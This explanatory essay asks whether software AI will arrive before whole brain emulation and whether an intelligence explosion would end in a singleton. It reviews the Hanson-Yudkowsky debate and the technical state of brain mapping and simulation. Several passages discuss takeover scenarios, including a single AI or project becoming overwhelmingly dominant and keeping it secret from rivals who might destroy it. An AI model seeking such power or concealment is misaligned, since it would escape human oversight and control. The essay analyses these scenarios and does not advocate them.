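# Will software AI arrive before whole brain emulation, and would it lead to a singleton?

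## The claim and its three parts

A machine with human-level intelligence could do intellectual work about as well as people do. Engineers could try to reach that level by writing or training software, or they could scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. According to a long-standing claim, software will get there first, then improve itself very fast, and the world will end up as a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The claim has three parts, and a person can accept any one of them while doubting the others.

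### Two routes to a human-level machine

On the software route, a company might fill a warehouse with specialised chips and set up a neural network on them. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The company feeds it text and computer code, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Later, the company gives the network problems with checkable answers and reinforces whatever led to the right ones. After some months, the system can carry out requests such as "find the fault in this program". Nobody wrote out the steps it follows or modelled it on a particular person's brain.

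The adjusting is called training, and running the finished system to get work out of it is called inference. Both use computing power, which is the amount of arithmetic the available chips can do in a given time. An algorithm is an exact step-by-step procedure, and a better one can reach the same ability with less computing power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do.

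On the other route, a laboratory would preserve a volunteer's brain, slice it very thinly, photograph the slices under microscopes, and have computers trace the nerve cells and their connections. It would then build a model in which each cell responds to its neighbours as the original cell did. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the aim as a software model faithful enough to behave much as the original brain would. If it worked, the model would recognise the volunteer's sister by her voice and tell the volunteer's old jokes. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, an emulation matches the internal causes of the brain's behaviour as well as the outward results, while a simulation matches only the results. A chatbot trained on the volunteer's letters might tell the same jokes, but it would be a simulation, because nothing inside it would correspond to the volunteer's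 neurons.

A running emulation (or "em") would also be a program, so its owners could copy it, pause it, or speed it up on faster chips. It would differ from software AI in that people would copy it from a particular brain instead of programming or training it.

In 2008, emulation was attractive as a research goal partly because its target was well defined, whereas AI researchers, as Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out, had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

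Software AI has since advanced a long way, while nobody has emulated a human brain. In December 2026 the strongest systems work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, alone or in large teams, using other programs as tools. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Whether they already count as AGI depends on how strictly one reads "nearly all".

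### Three premises

Written out, the claim is a chain:

1. Software AI arrives before whole brain emulation.
2. Its arrival sets off a software intelligence explosion.
3. The explosion ends in a singleton.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine ability that comes from machines improving machines. In a software intelligence explosion, the whole rise comes from better software on a fixed stock of hardware. For example, an AI finds a better training algorithm, which lets the same chips support a more capable AI or more copies of it, and these then look for the next improvement.

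Software AI could come first without causing an intelligence explosion. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the experiments might need more chips than anyone owns. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson's second post discussed Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop had been too weak, because too little of what the team produced improved its own ability to produce. That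 seems a fair reply, since Engelbart's tools left the researchers' brains as they were, while an AI that improves AI would be changing the researcher. But it doesn't settle how strong the new feedback loop would be.

An explosion might also produce several powers instead of a singleton. If three companies are a few months apart and ideas leak between them, all three may advance together. Hanson's precedent was the Industrial Revolution. The first places to industrialise gained an advantage, but they still needed the wider economy, and others copied them. Yudkowsky added that a technology can give its owner the option of becoming a singleton, but the owner might decline to use it.

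A singleton also doesn't depend on software AI. Yudkowsky counted a federated world government with its own military as one kind. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how emulations could help states form a singleton by treaty. Suppose two states distrust each other, and each has a staff of emulations copied from people it trusts. They could set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, limit the teams to short public messages, and regularly reset every inspector to an earlier saved version, so that nobody could carry secrets home. Each state could then admit inspectors it would otherwise keep out. Shulman argues that enough of these arrangements could add up to a global singleton, with no single winner at any stage.

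A small calculation shows how the premises combine. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Let the chance that software AI comes first be 0.9. Let the chance of an explosion, in those futures where software comes first, be 0.5. And let the chance of a singleton, in those futures where software comes first and an explosion follows, be 0.4. The chance that the whole claim comes true is then

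0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

Someone can think each premise is more likely than not and still find the whole claim improbable. Three premises at 0.7 each multiply to about 0.34, and even three at 0.9 each multiply to only 0.73.

The chance of a singleton by any route is higher than the product, because the other branches contribute something too. Suppose a singleton has a 0.1 chance of forming where software comes first without an explosion, and a 0.3 chance where emulation comes first. (The sums leave out futures in which neither route succeeds.)

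| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of a singleton within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software first, explosion | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Software first, no explosion | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Emulation first | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.255 |

On these made-up figures, the claim has an 18 percent chance of being true and a singleton has about a 25 percent chance of forming. An argument that refutes the claim may therefore leave much of the chance of a singleton unchanged.

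Each later probability must assume that the earlier premises have come true. Multiplying three unconditional estimates would give the wrong answer because the premises affect one another. For example, an intelligence explosion that takes a week leaves rivals almost no time to catch up, while one that takes ten years leaves plenty, so a change in the expected speed should also change the estimated chance of a singleton.

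Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate shows this dependence. Yudkowsky said the argument would still hold if the explosion took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but has been done before. Their disagreement had come to depend on secrecy as well as the speed of self-improvement.

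### How the question took shape

The premise about an intelligence explosion is the oldest of the three. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He left open how the first such machine would be built, holding that its builders would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. His reasoning implies that machines would improve, but not how quickly. A better machine might come an afternoon or thirty years after the one before it, and most of the later dispute is about how long this would take.

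The 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom, which grew out of an Oxford workshop held the year before, was the first detailed technical plan for emulation. The workshop deliberately avoided social and economic consequences, so Sandberg and Bostrom take no position in the report on intelligence explosions or singletons. The report lists the technologies that would have to be built and the uncertainties that experiments could reduce. Shulman took its estimates to suggest that emulation might be feasible by mid-century.

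The blog debate at the end of 2008 combined the three premises. Yudkowsky held all of them: software AI would come first, it would improve itself explosively, and one AI would probably become dominant. Hanson expected emulations first and no singleton. He relied on trends suggesting that emulation would take about two to six decades, and he thought the leading emulation project could hardly be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He also expected very fast growth, but across an economy of competing emulations and their owners. He put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and believed Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent. In their live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky said there was "very strong reason" to expect an explosion confined to one place.

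Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they were describing different periods. James Miller, who contributed a guest post, observed that Hanson was mostly describing the world just after the first emulations, and Yudkowsky the world just after an intelligence explosion. If a long time separates the two events, both could be right.

In the debate, both men wrote about "hand-coded" AI. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a few deep insights, and liked someone else's phrase for it, "a brain in a box in a basement". The leading systems of 2026 came from large companies that train networks using enormous computing power. Those companies are hard to hide, and several are close to one another in capability, so Yudkowsky's picture is a poor guide to how a singleton might form today. The explosion premise still holds, because an AI can also improve training algorithms.

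Carl Shulman, another guest in the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, argued that emulations could also improve explosively. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the leading project can fill its hardware with copies of its best engineers and have them make emulations cheaper. Each gain in efficiency lets it run more engineers. Shulman imagined a national project that scans only loyal experts, tests the copies exhaustively, and becomes a global singleton. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay so united ("Ever watch twins fight?") and thought that profit-seeking firms would choose whom to scan by skill. If Shulman is right, the other two parts of the claim could hold even if emulations arrive before software AI.

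Two years later, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that the later the software breakthrough comes, the more spare computing power will be available and the faster the explosion will be. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog summary of their talk, adds that spare hardware could have the same effect with emulations if neuroscience turned out to be the bottleneck.

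Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set out the case for an intelligence explosion in a 2012 book chapter. An earlier, shorter outline by Salamon and Bostrom in *The Intelligence Explosion* gives four reasons to expect a fast transition after the first human-level AI. Programs can run faster than brains on fast enough hardware. They can be copied until they fill the available machines. Developers can edit and test them quickly. An AI that improves itself also improves the system making the improvements. Speed and copying apply equally to emulations, but editing probably applies less, because nobody designed the brain to be edited. Salamon and Bostrom concluded that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff was comparatively small but not negligible. Their reasons concern machines in general and don't establish whether one project or many would benefit.

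Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience. Bostrom leaned towards all three premises, though less firmly than Yudkowsky had, and tied the chance of a singleton to the speed of the takeoff. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom suggested that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, software that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular brain, before it produced a faithful copy of anyone. If emulations did come first, people might still build software AI afterwards, in a second transition. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, notes that emulations could extend the leading group's lead, perhaps by enough for it to develop AI with little interference from others.

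## How a brain would be emulated, and how far the work has got

To emulate a brain, researchers would record its activity, map its wiring and build a computer model that matches both the recordings and the map. No one has done this for any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. Mapping is the most advanced step, and its cost is falling fast. Researchers know least about the rules by which a brain learns.

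### A minimum standard

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, a model that matches the brain's inner workings, leaves open how much detail the model must have. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, propose a minimum. The web edition of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets it out briefly. The model must have:

- nearly all of the animal's neurons
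- an accurate connectome, which is a map of the neurons and of the synapses (the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another)
- different types of cell, because neurons vary in how they respond
- at least a simple electrical model of each neuron
- time steps short enough to follow spikes, the millisecond-long pulses that most neurons use to signal

"Nearly all" means 95 percent in the web edition and 90 percent in the full text.

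A model can meet this standard and still be a poor copy. Its faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match the living animal, is measured separately.

The report's list leaves out learning, but Schons, who led the work on the report, argues for a longer list in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). It adds changes in the wiring caused by activity, chemical systems such as hormones, and some cells other than neurons. No existing model includes everything on the longer list.

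### Slicing, imaging and tracing

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons in roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To follow the fibres and find the synapses, researchers need images in which each point represents a cube 10 to 20 nanometres across.

No microscope can do that inside a living head, so mapping a brain destroys it. Technicians flush the brain with chemicals that preserve the tissue, remove it, and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each section, and software lines up the pictures. At 20 nanometres per section, a fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 sections, and a torn or missing one can interrupt the tracing.

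The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty such microscopes, running day and night, would take about four years to image a mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the web forum LessWrong, scales this up to a human brain, which is about 2,400 times larger. The result is roughly 190,000 microscope-years and a cost of around $100 billion. Schons also gets about $100 billion for a first human map, by multiplying the expected cost of a mouse map by 1,000. Both figures are extrapolations from mouse projects that nobody has yet carried out.

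Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper than electron microscopy. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water until the tissue's parts are 16 or more times farther apart. They can then see the synapses with a light microscope, as well as coloured labels attached to particular proteins. Electron microscopes give only grey images with little chemical information.

In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this method to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours with a standard microscope. At that pace a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Faster optics exist, but so far their images are too coarse for tracing every neuron. The LessWrong memo estimates that combining them with the new tissue preparation would cut the work to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion. Finishing in one year would require 16,000 microscopes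 and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. The estimate is rough and assumes equipment that nobody has built, and each extra round of protein labelling would add to it. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but the chemical preparation would still take several weeks.

The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes at two bytes per point. One compression method has shrunk similar images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 20 million terabytes. Storage would be expensive, but probably not an obstacle.

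Next, software traces each neuron through the stack of images. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two into one. People have to find and correct these errors, and until recently this proofreading was by far the most expensive step. Correcting just the nearby branches of a large neuron in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that for a complete mouse connectome, imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion.

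Correcting a map of a whole human brain by hand is infeasible. Reviewers of one sample of human cortex needed over 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google researchers described in 2025, made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. That speedup would still leave 3.6 billion hours of work, so mapping a human brain would require almost fully automatic proofreading.

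E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, takes a second approach to the problem. It has neurons produce random combinations of 18 marker proteins, so that each cell carries a kind of barcode. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron across a gap. In a test on mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with these barcodes than with a single colour label.

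The full cost per neuron, from preparation to proofreading, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons estimates that for a connectome to cost a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Tracing neurons is largely a software problem, so progress in software AI should bring costs closer to those targets. AI will do less to speed up the cutting, staining and scanning.

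### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons are in contact. A working model also requires data on how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how that cell responds. Electron microscope images provide only part of this data, because they show little about the receptors and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) that govern these properties.

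The clearest evidence that a wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain comes from the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In a 2023 experiment, Randi and colleagues used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head while watching the others, to measure how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome, the map of synapses, did not predict. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch, and the connectome leaves those links out.

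Many of these chemicals are neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond instead of passing on a single message. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small proteins of this kind, and researchers have matched them to receptors in 461 pairings. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them. Some work over hours, others within seconds.

Researchers can try to recover the missing information by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it behaves the same way. Recording alone is often not enough, because many different model settings can produce the same activity. Switching a neuron on or off and seeing what changes elsewhere narrows the possibilities much faster. This is practical in worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can add genes that make neurons respond to light and glow when active.

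Even in these animals, nobody has recorded 90 percent of the neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of a fish larva's brain, and they are mostly too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, researchers have recorded up to a million neurons at a time, just over 1 percent of the brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so these recordings miss the deeper regions. In people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons from a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

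The builders of a human emulation would therefore have to infer how most of the brain's cells behave from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues favour learning this relationship in small animals, where researchers can measure both the cells' behaviour and their structure and chemistry, and then applying it to larger brains. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found some encouraging evidence. They measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. But their study covered only one property in one part of the brain. Schons calls the general approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

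### Why present models cannot learn

Even if researchers had every synapse's strength right at the moment of the scan, those strengths would soon change in a living brain. Some synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after heavy use. Others change over minutes or hours and stay changed, which is probably how the brain stores memories. Over days and weeks, neurons form new synapses and lose old ones.

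Most brain models include only the quickest of these changes, so the long-term strength of their synapses stays fixed. The two human-scale designs that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs have this limitation, so neither could form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares such a model to a neural network with frozen weights, and suggests that it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but no longer.

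This would spoil most of the proposed uses. For example, the copied engineers in Shulman's scenario would make little progress if they forgot each test result before the next test.

Under one of the best-known rules for learning, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. Rules like this reproduce the results of laboratory experiments that stimulate neurons in set patterns, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual synapses in a living brain for hours or days, but the microscopes with the finest resolution need dead tissue and can capture each synapse only once.

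The memo argues that small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment processing is robust. Learning seems more delicate, since benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the forming of memories, and lack of sleep badly disrupts storing them. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble a person after years on a drug, recognisable but with altered moods and habits of learning. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has a model good enough to test it.

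One way to get the rules would be to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them at set times to see what had changed. The memo puts the cost at about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. These figures are very rough, since they rely on appendices that Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote, and nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. If people differ mainly in their wiring and share most of the rules, the same results could be used for every later emulation, so most of the expense might be a one-off.

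### Running the model

The simplest spiking model treats a neuron as a leaky container of electric charge. Its voltage *u* follows the equation

τ × du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R × I

where *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the cell's electrical resistance, *u₀* is its resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When *u* reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. This takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond. A more realistic model follows the ion channels as well, and may divide the neuron into several compartments. It can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.

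In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much detail is needed, which is still unknown. For models at the simpler end, the web edition of the report gives about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). For a mouse brain it gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes.

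The full text gives a much lower figure for the mouse, about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Synapses probably account for the difference. The lower figure is the number of neurons multiplied by the work each one needs, and the LessWrong memo attributes 98 percent of the computation in a detailed human model to synapses. Programs can avoid much of that work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of every tenth of a millisecond.

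Memory requirements are harder to reduce. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, so storing one four-byte number for each takes about 0.7 petabytes, and even a simple synapse model may need several numbers. The memo's central estimate for one emulation running at the speed of a living brain is 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Schons also gives 20,000 chips.

That may be optimistic by the memo's own figures. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the memo's 3 to 5 petabytes of stored synapse state would take about 37,000 to 62,000 chips. The central estimate fits better with the 1 to 3 petabytes in the report. The memo cites a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. By its calculation, all of them together could run about 2,000 emulations, so early emulations would be very expensive workers.

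The largest trial so far supports the view that moving data is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It ran about 120 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another. The model also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the team guessed its wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. The trial shows that a computer can handle that many units, but it provides little evidence about whether they would behave like a brain.

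A running emulation would also need a real or simulated body to supply sights and sounds and carry out its movements. It is unclear how closely that body must match the original. Some learned skills depend on the length and weight of a person's own limbs, and hormones from the body affect mood. But people who lose limbs or receive artificial hearing remain themselves, which suggests that a rough substitute might be enough if the emulation could adapt to it, which would require synapses that can change.

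### Worms and fish

White and colleagues finished mapping the worm's connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens. Nobody has emulated the worm since, partly because its small size makes some things harder. Its head swings about as it crawls, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Also, 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

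BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is among the most complete attempts. It models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, and filled in the others by grouping neurons with similar roles. Then they adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The virtual worm has 96 muscles, senses its surroundings as it moves, and can zigzag towards food much as a real worm does. When the researchers removed the synapses or the neurons' branches, the virtual worm moved forward less well, so its movement depended at least partly on the network.

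BAAIWorm still falls well short of the minimum standard. It leaves out more than half the worm's neurons, its synaptic strengths were fitted rather than measured, and it cannot learn. The zigzagging it reproduces is only one of many things a worm does.

Simeon and colleagues tried the opposite approach in 2024. They trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next, with no biological detail built in. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds. If the trend they found continued, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even if that worked, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

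Larval zebrafish are easier to record because they are transparent. A group from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded the activity of over 70,000 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in one such fish for two hours, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. This gives them both activity and wiring data for almost a whole vertebrate brain. When Schons wrote in 2026, people were still proofreading the wiring map.

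In a smaller fish study, Vishwanathan and colleagues used a wiring map of about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses from one fish's brainstem to build a very simple model of how the fish holds its eyes still. The model correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons would respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

### Flies

Fruit flies have provided the best test of whether a whole-brain map leads to a working model. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released a proofread map of a male's whole central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Earlier maps of the brain and cord came from different flies, so nobody could trace one animal's wiring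 through both.

Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a simulation. They represented more than 127,000 neurons with the leaky-container model and based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses in it. They used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to determine whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The only number they had to adjust was a general scale for how strongly synapses act. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

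They then switched on other virtual neurons involved in taste and grooming, compared the results with experiments on real flies, and found that 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. The model had only one adjustable number, which left the team little room to fit it to the experimental results. Most of the success must therefore come from the wiring and the chemical predictions. This is the strongest evidence yet that a connectome can yield working predictions without recordings from every cell. Shiu also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report and owns a stake in Eon Systems, a company that works in the field.

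The model has about 91 percent of the brain's neurons, which meets the 90 percent threshold in the report's full text but not the 95 percent threshold in the web edition. It makes other large simplifications. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. It treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals, and it cannot learn. Feeding and grooming are also well-studied behaviours with fairly direct circuits. Schons compares this stage to modelling a bird's wingbeat in a steady wind.

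Other groups have simulated the fly's body. NeuroMechFly is a virtual fly with 65 body segments that can walk, groom, and follow a scent around obstacles. To let it follow another fly, its makers gave it a visual system that Lappalainen and colleagues had modelled on the fly's wiring and trained to detect motion. Vaxenburg and colleagues made a virtual fly that both walks and flies, with rapid turns copied from real flights. An ordinary artificial neural network, trained by imitation and by trial and error, controls it.

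Lifelike movement is weak evidence of emulation, because an artificial controller can learn to move a realistic fly body without using any of the fly's own circuits. A better test is to silence the same neuron in the virtual fly and in a living one, and check whether both change in the same way. Shiu's team did this for feeding, but their model had no body.

### Mice and humans

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. In the MICrONS project, researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, then imaged the tissue and found some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of the neurons' outgoing fibres. Projects now under way aim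 to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain.

Estimates of the time needed to map a whole mouse brain have fallen quickly. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 report estimated that a full map would take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a path to one in about five years, thanks to expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. The essay gives the cost as $100 million in one place and in the low hundreds of millions in another. All three methods are real advances, but none has yet worked on a whole mouse brain.

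Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. In 2020 the Allen Institute in Seattle built a model of a column of visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its wiring is based on statistics from many experiments, not copied from any one mouse. The model reproduced several features of how real neurons respond to moving patterns, and independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about wiring.

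In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings from mice watching films. It could predict how the neurons would respond to new films, and a core trained on eight mice could be adapted to other mice with little extra data. The network may be more useful in practice than the Allen model, but it too is only a simulation.

The largest map of human brain tissue also covers about one cubic millimetre, from a sample that surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published it in 2024. It contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and the first release included 104 proofread cells. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger.

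A successful human emulation might not be a copy of any particular person. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains to get enough, so Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, without any individual's memories or personality. Hanson's and Shulman's scenarios depend on scanning people chosen for their skill or loyalty. A generic brain would lack those people's training, and would have to be able to learn before it could acquire any of its own.

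## The arguments about which route is easier

People who expected emulation first thought copying an intelligent system should be easier than inventing one, though they knew that work on emulation had barely begun. People who expected software first answered that anyone who learned enough to copy a brain could build something simpler sooner.

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that to emulate a brain, researchers would need detailed facts about its parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They would not need a theory of how thinking works or of why the brain is laid out as it is. An AI programmer in 2008 seemed to need a theory of how thinking works, and nobody had one.

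Brain researchers often can't tell which details of a brain they need to copy. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) points out that a wiring map omits far more detail than researchers could measure and simulate, so they must choose what to leave out. Byrnes argues that they can't choose well without understanding what the brain is doing.

Shiu's fly model suggests that this claim is slightly overstated, since a rough copy of some simple circuits worked without a general theory of the fly's brain. But nobody has yet copied an animal's ability to learn, with or without understanding how that ability works.

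Emulation also looks like a project that a government could plan and fund, since it could buy the microscopes and chips and hire the technicians. It couldn't simply buy the insights that software AI may need. Byrnes accepts this argument for mapping the brain, where the open questions about microscopes, tissue preparation and image processing are narrow enough for engineers to work through, but not for turning the map into a running brain, which involves "unknown unknowns" on which experts disagree. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, also named neuroscience as the most likely bottleneck, ahead of imaging and hardware.

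Companies can now often get a better AI system by spending more money to train a larger network on more chips. The LessWrong memo on emulation estimates that the world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and probably only tens of millions of dollars on emulation. Even if emulation were the easier problem, at those rates it would have to make thousands of times more progress per dollar to keep up.

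### Intelligence as a large set of tools

Robin Hanson had a further reason to expect emulation first, based on his view of intelligence. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*), he said that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. Living things and industrial economies improve through many small changes, and he expected minds to do the same. On this view, even insects handle so many small, messy problems that nobody could yet write software to handle them all.

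If intelligence depends on many separate tools, no team can find one grand insight that supplies them all, and programmers must collect them one at a time. A brain already contains a full set, so an emulation would get them all at once, including the ones nobody has identified.

Hanson's evidence came from the history of innovation. The distribution of citations among papers looks the same in every field, and the few most-cited papers receive only a small share of the total. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was an unusually large step, but Hanson thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

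The chance that AI arrives surprisingly early depends on how many discoveries it needs. Suppose it needs one great discovery, which could come in any year, and the average wait is two centuries. The chance is then 1 in 200 each year, or nearly 10 percent over the next twenty years. If AI instead needs thousands of small discoveries, their delays tend to average out. In Hanson's illustration, the total wait would then be within about 10 percent of the expected two centuries, so the chance of AI in the next twenty years would be almost zero.

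The weak point is the assumption that people must collect the tools themselves. A neural network learns grammar, arithmetic and how to find bugs in programs from examples. Intelligence may well be a large collection of tools, as Hanson says, but a general learning method may still be the quickest way to get them. Smooth progress can also be fast. The locomotive record shows how large the jumps were, but the argument for emulation also needs an estimate of how fast AI was progressing.

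### Hanson's survey

Hanson got that estimate by asking people. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post with additions until 2017, Hanson describes returning to a conference on probability in AI after two decades. Hanson had worked in the field from 1985 to 1993, and guessed that it had come 5 to 10 percent of the way from where it stood twenty years earlier to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few others there with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. Hanson then asked experts in other areas the same question at conferences and talks.

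The arithmetic is simple. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the whole journey takes 20/*f* years, of which twenty have already gone:

years remaining = 20/*f* − 20

At 10 percent, that leaves 180 years, and at 5 percent it leaves 380. Hanson's post concluded that AI was at least a century away, and later writing by Hanson put the figure at two to four centuries. Some of the individual answers were far from the typical range:

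| Expert and field | Distance covered in 20 years | Years remaining at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | past human level already | 0 |

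(Constraint satisfaction means finding an arrangement that obeys a list of rules, such as a school timetable.)

One problem is that the sample was about fifteen people Hanson happened to meet, one of whom studied human vision. He did have a sensible reason for asking about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define the field to fit its successes.

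The finding of no acceleration also weakened as more people answered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts nine people who commented on the pace: four thought it was rising, three thought it was steady and two thought it was falling. Three of the four who thought it was rising answered in 2015 or 2016, and said the speed-up had come only in the previous few years, when large neural networks were taking over much of the field.

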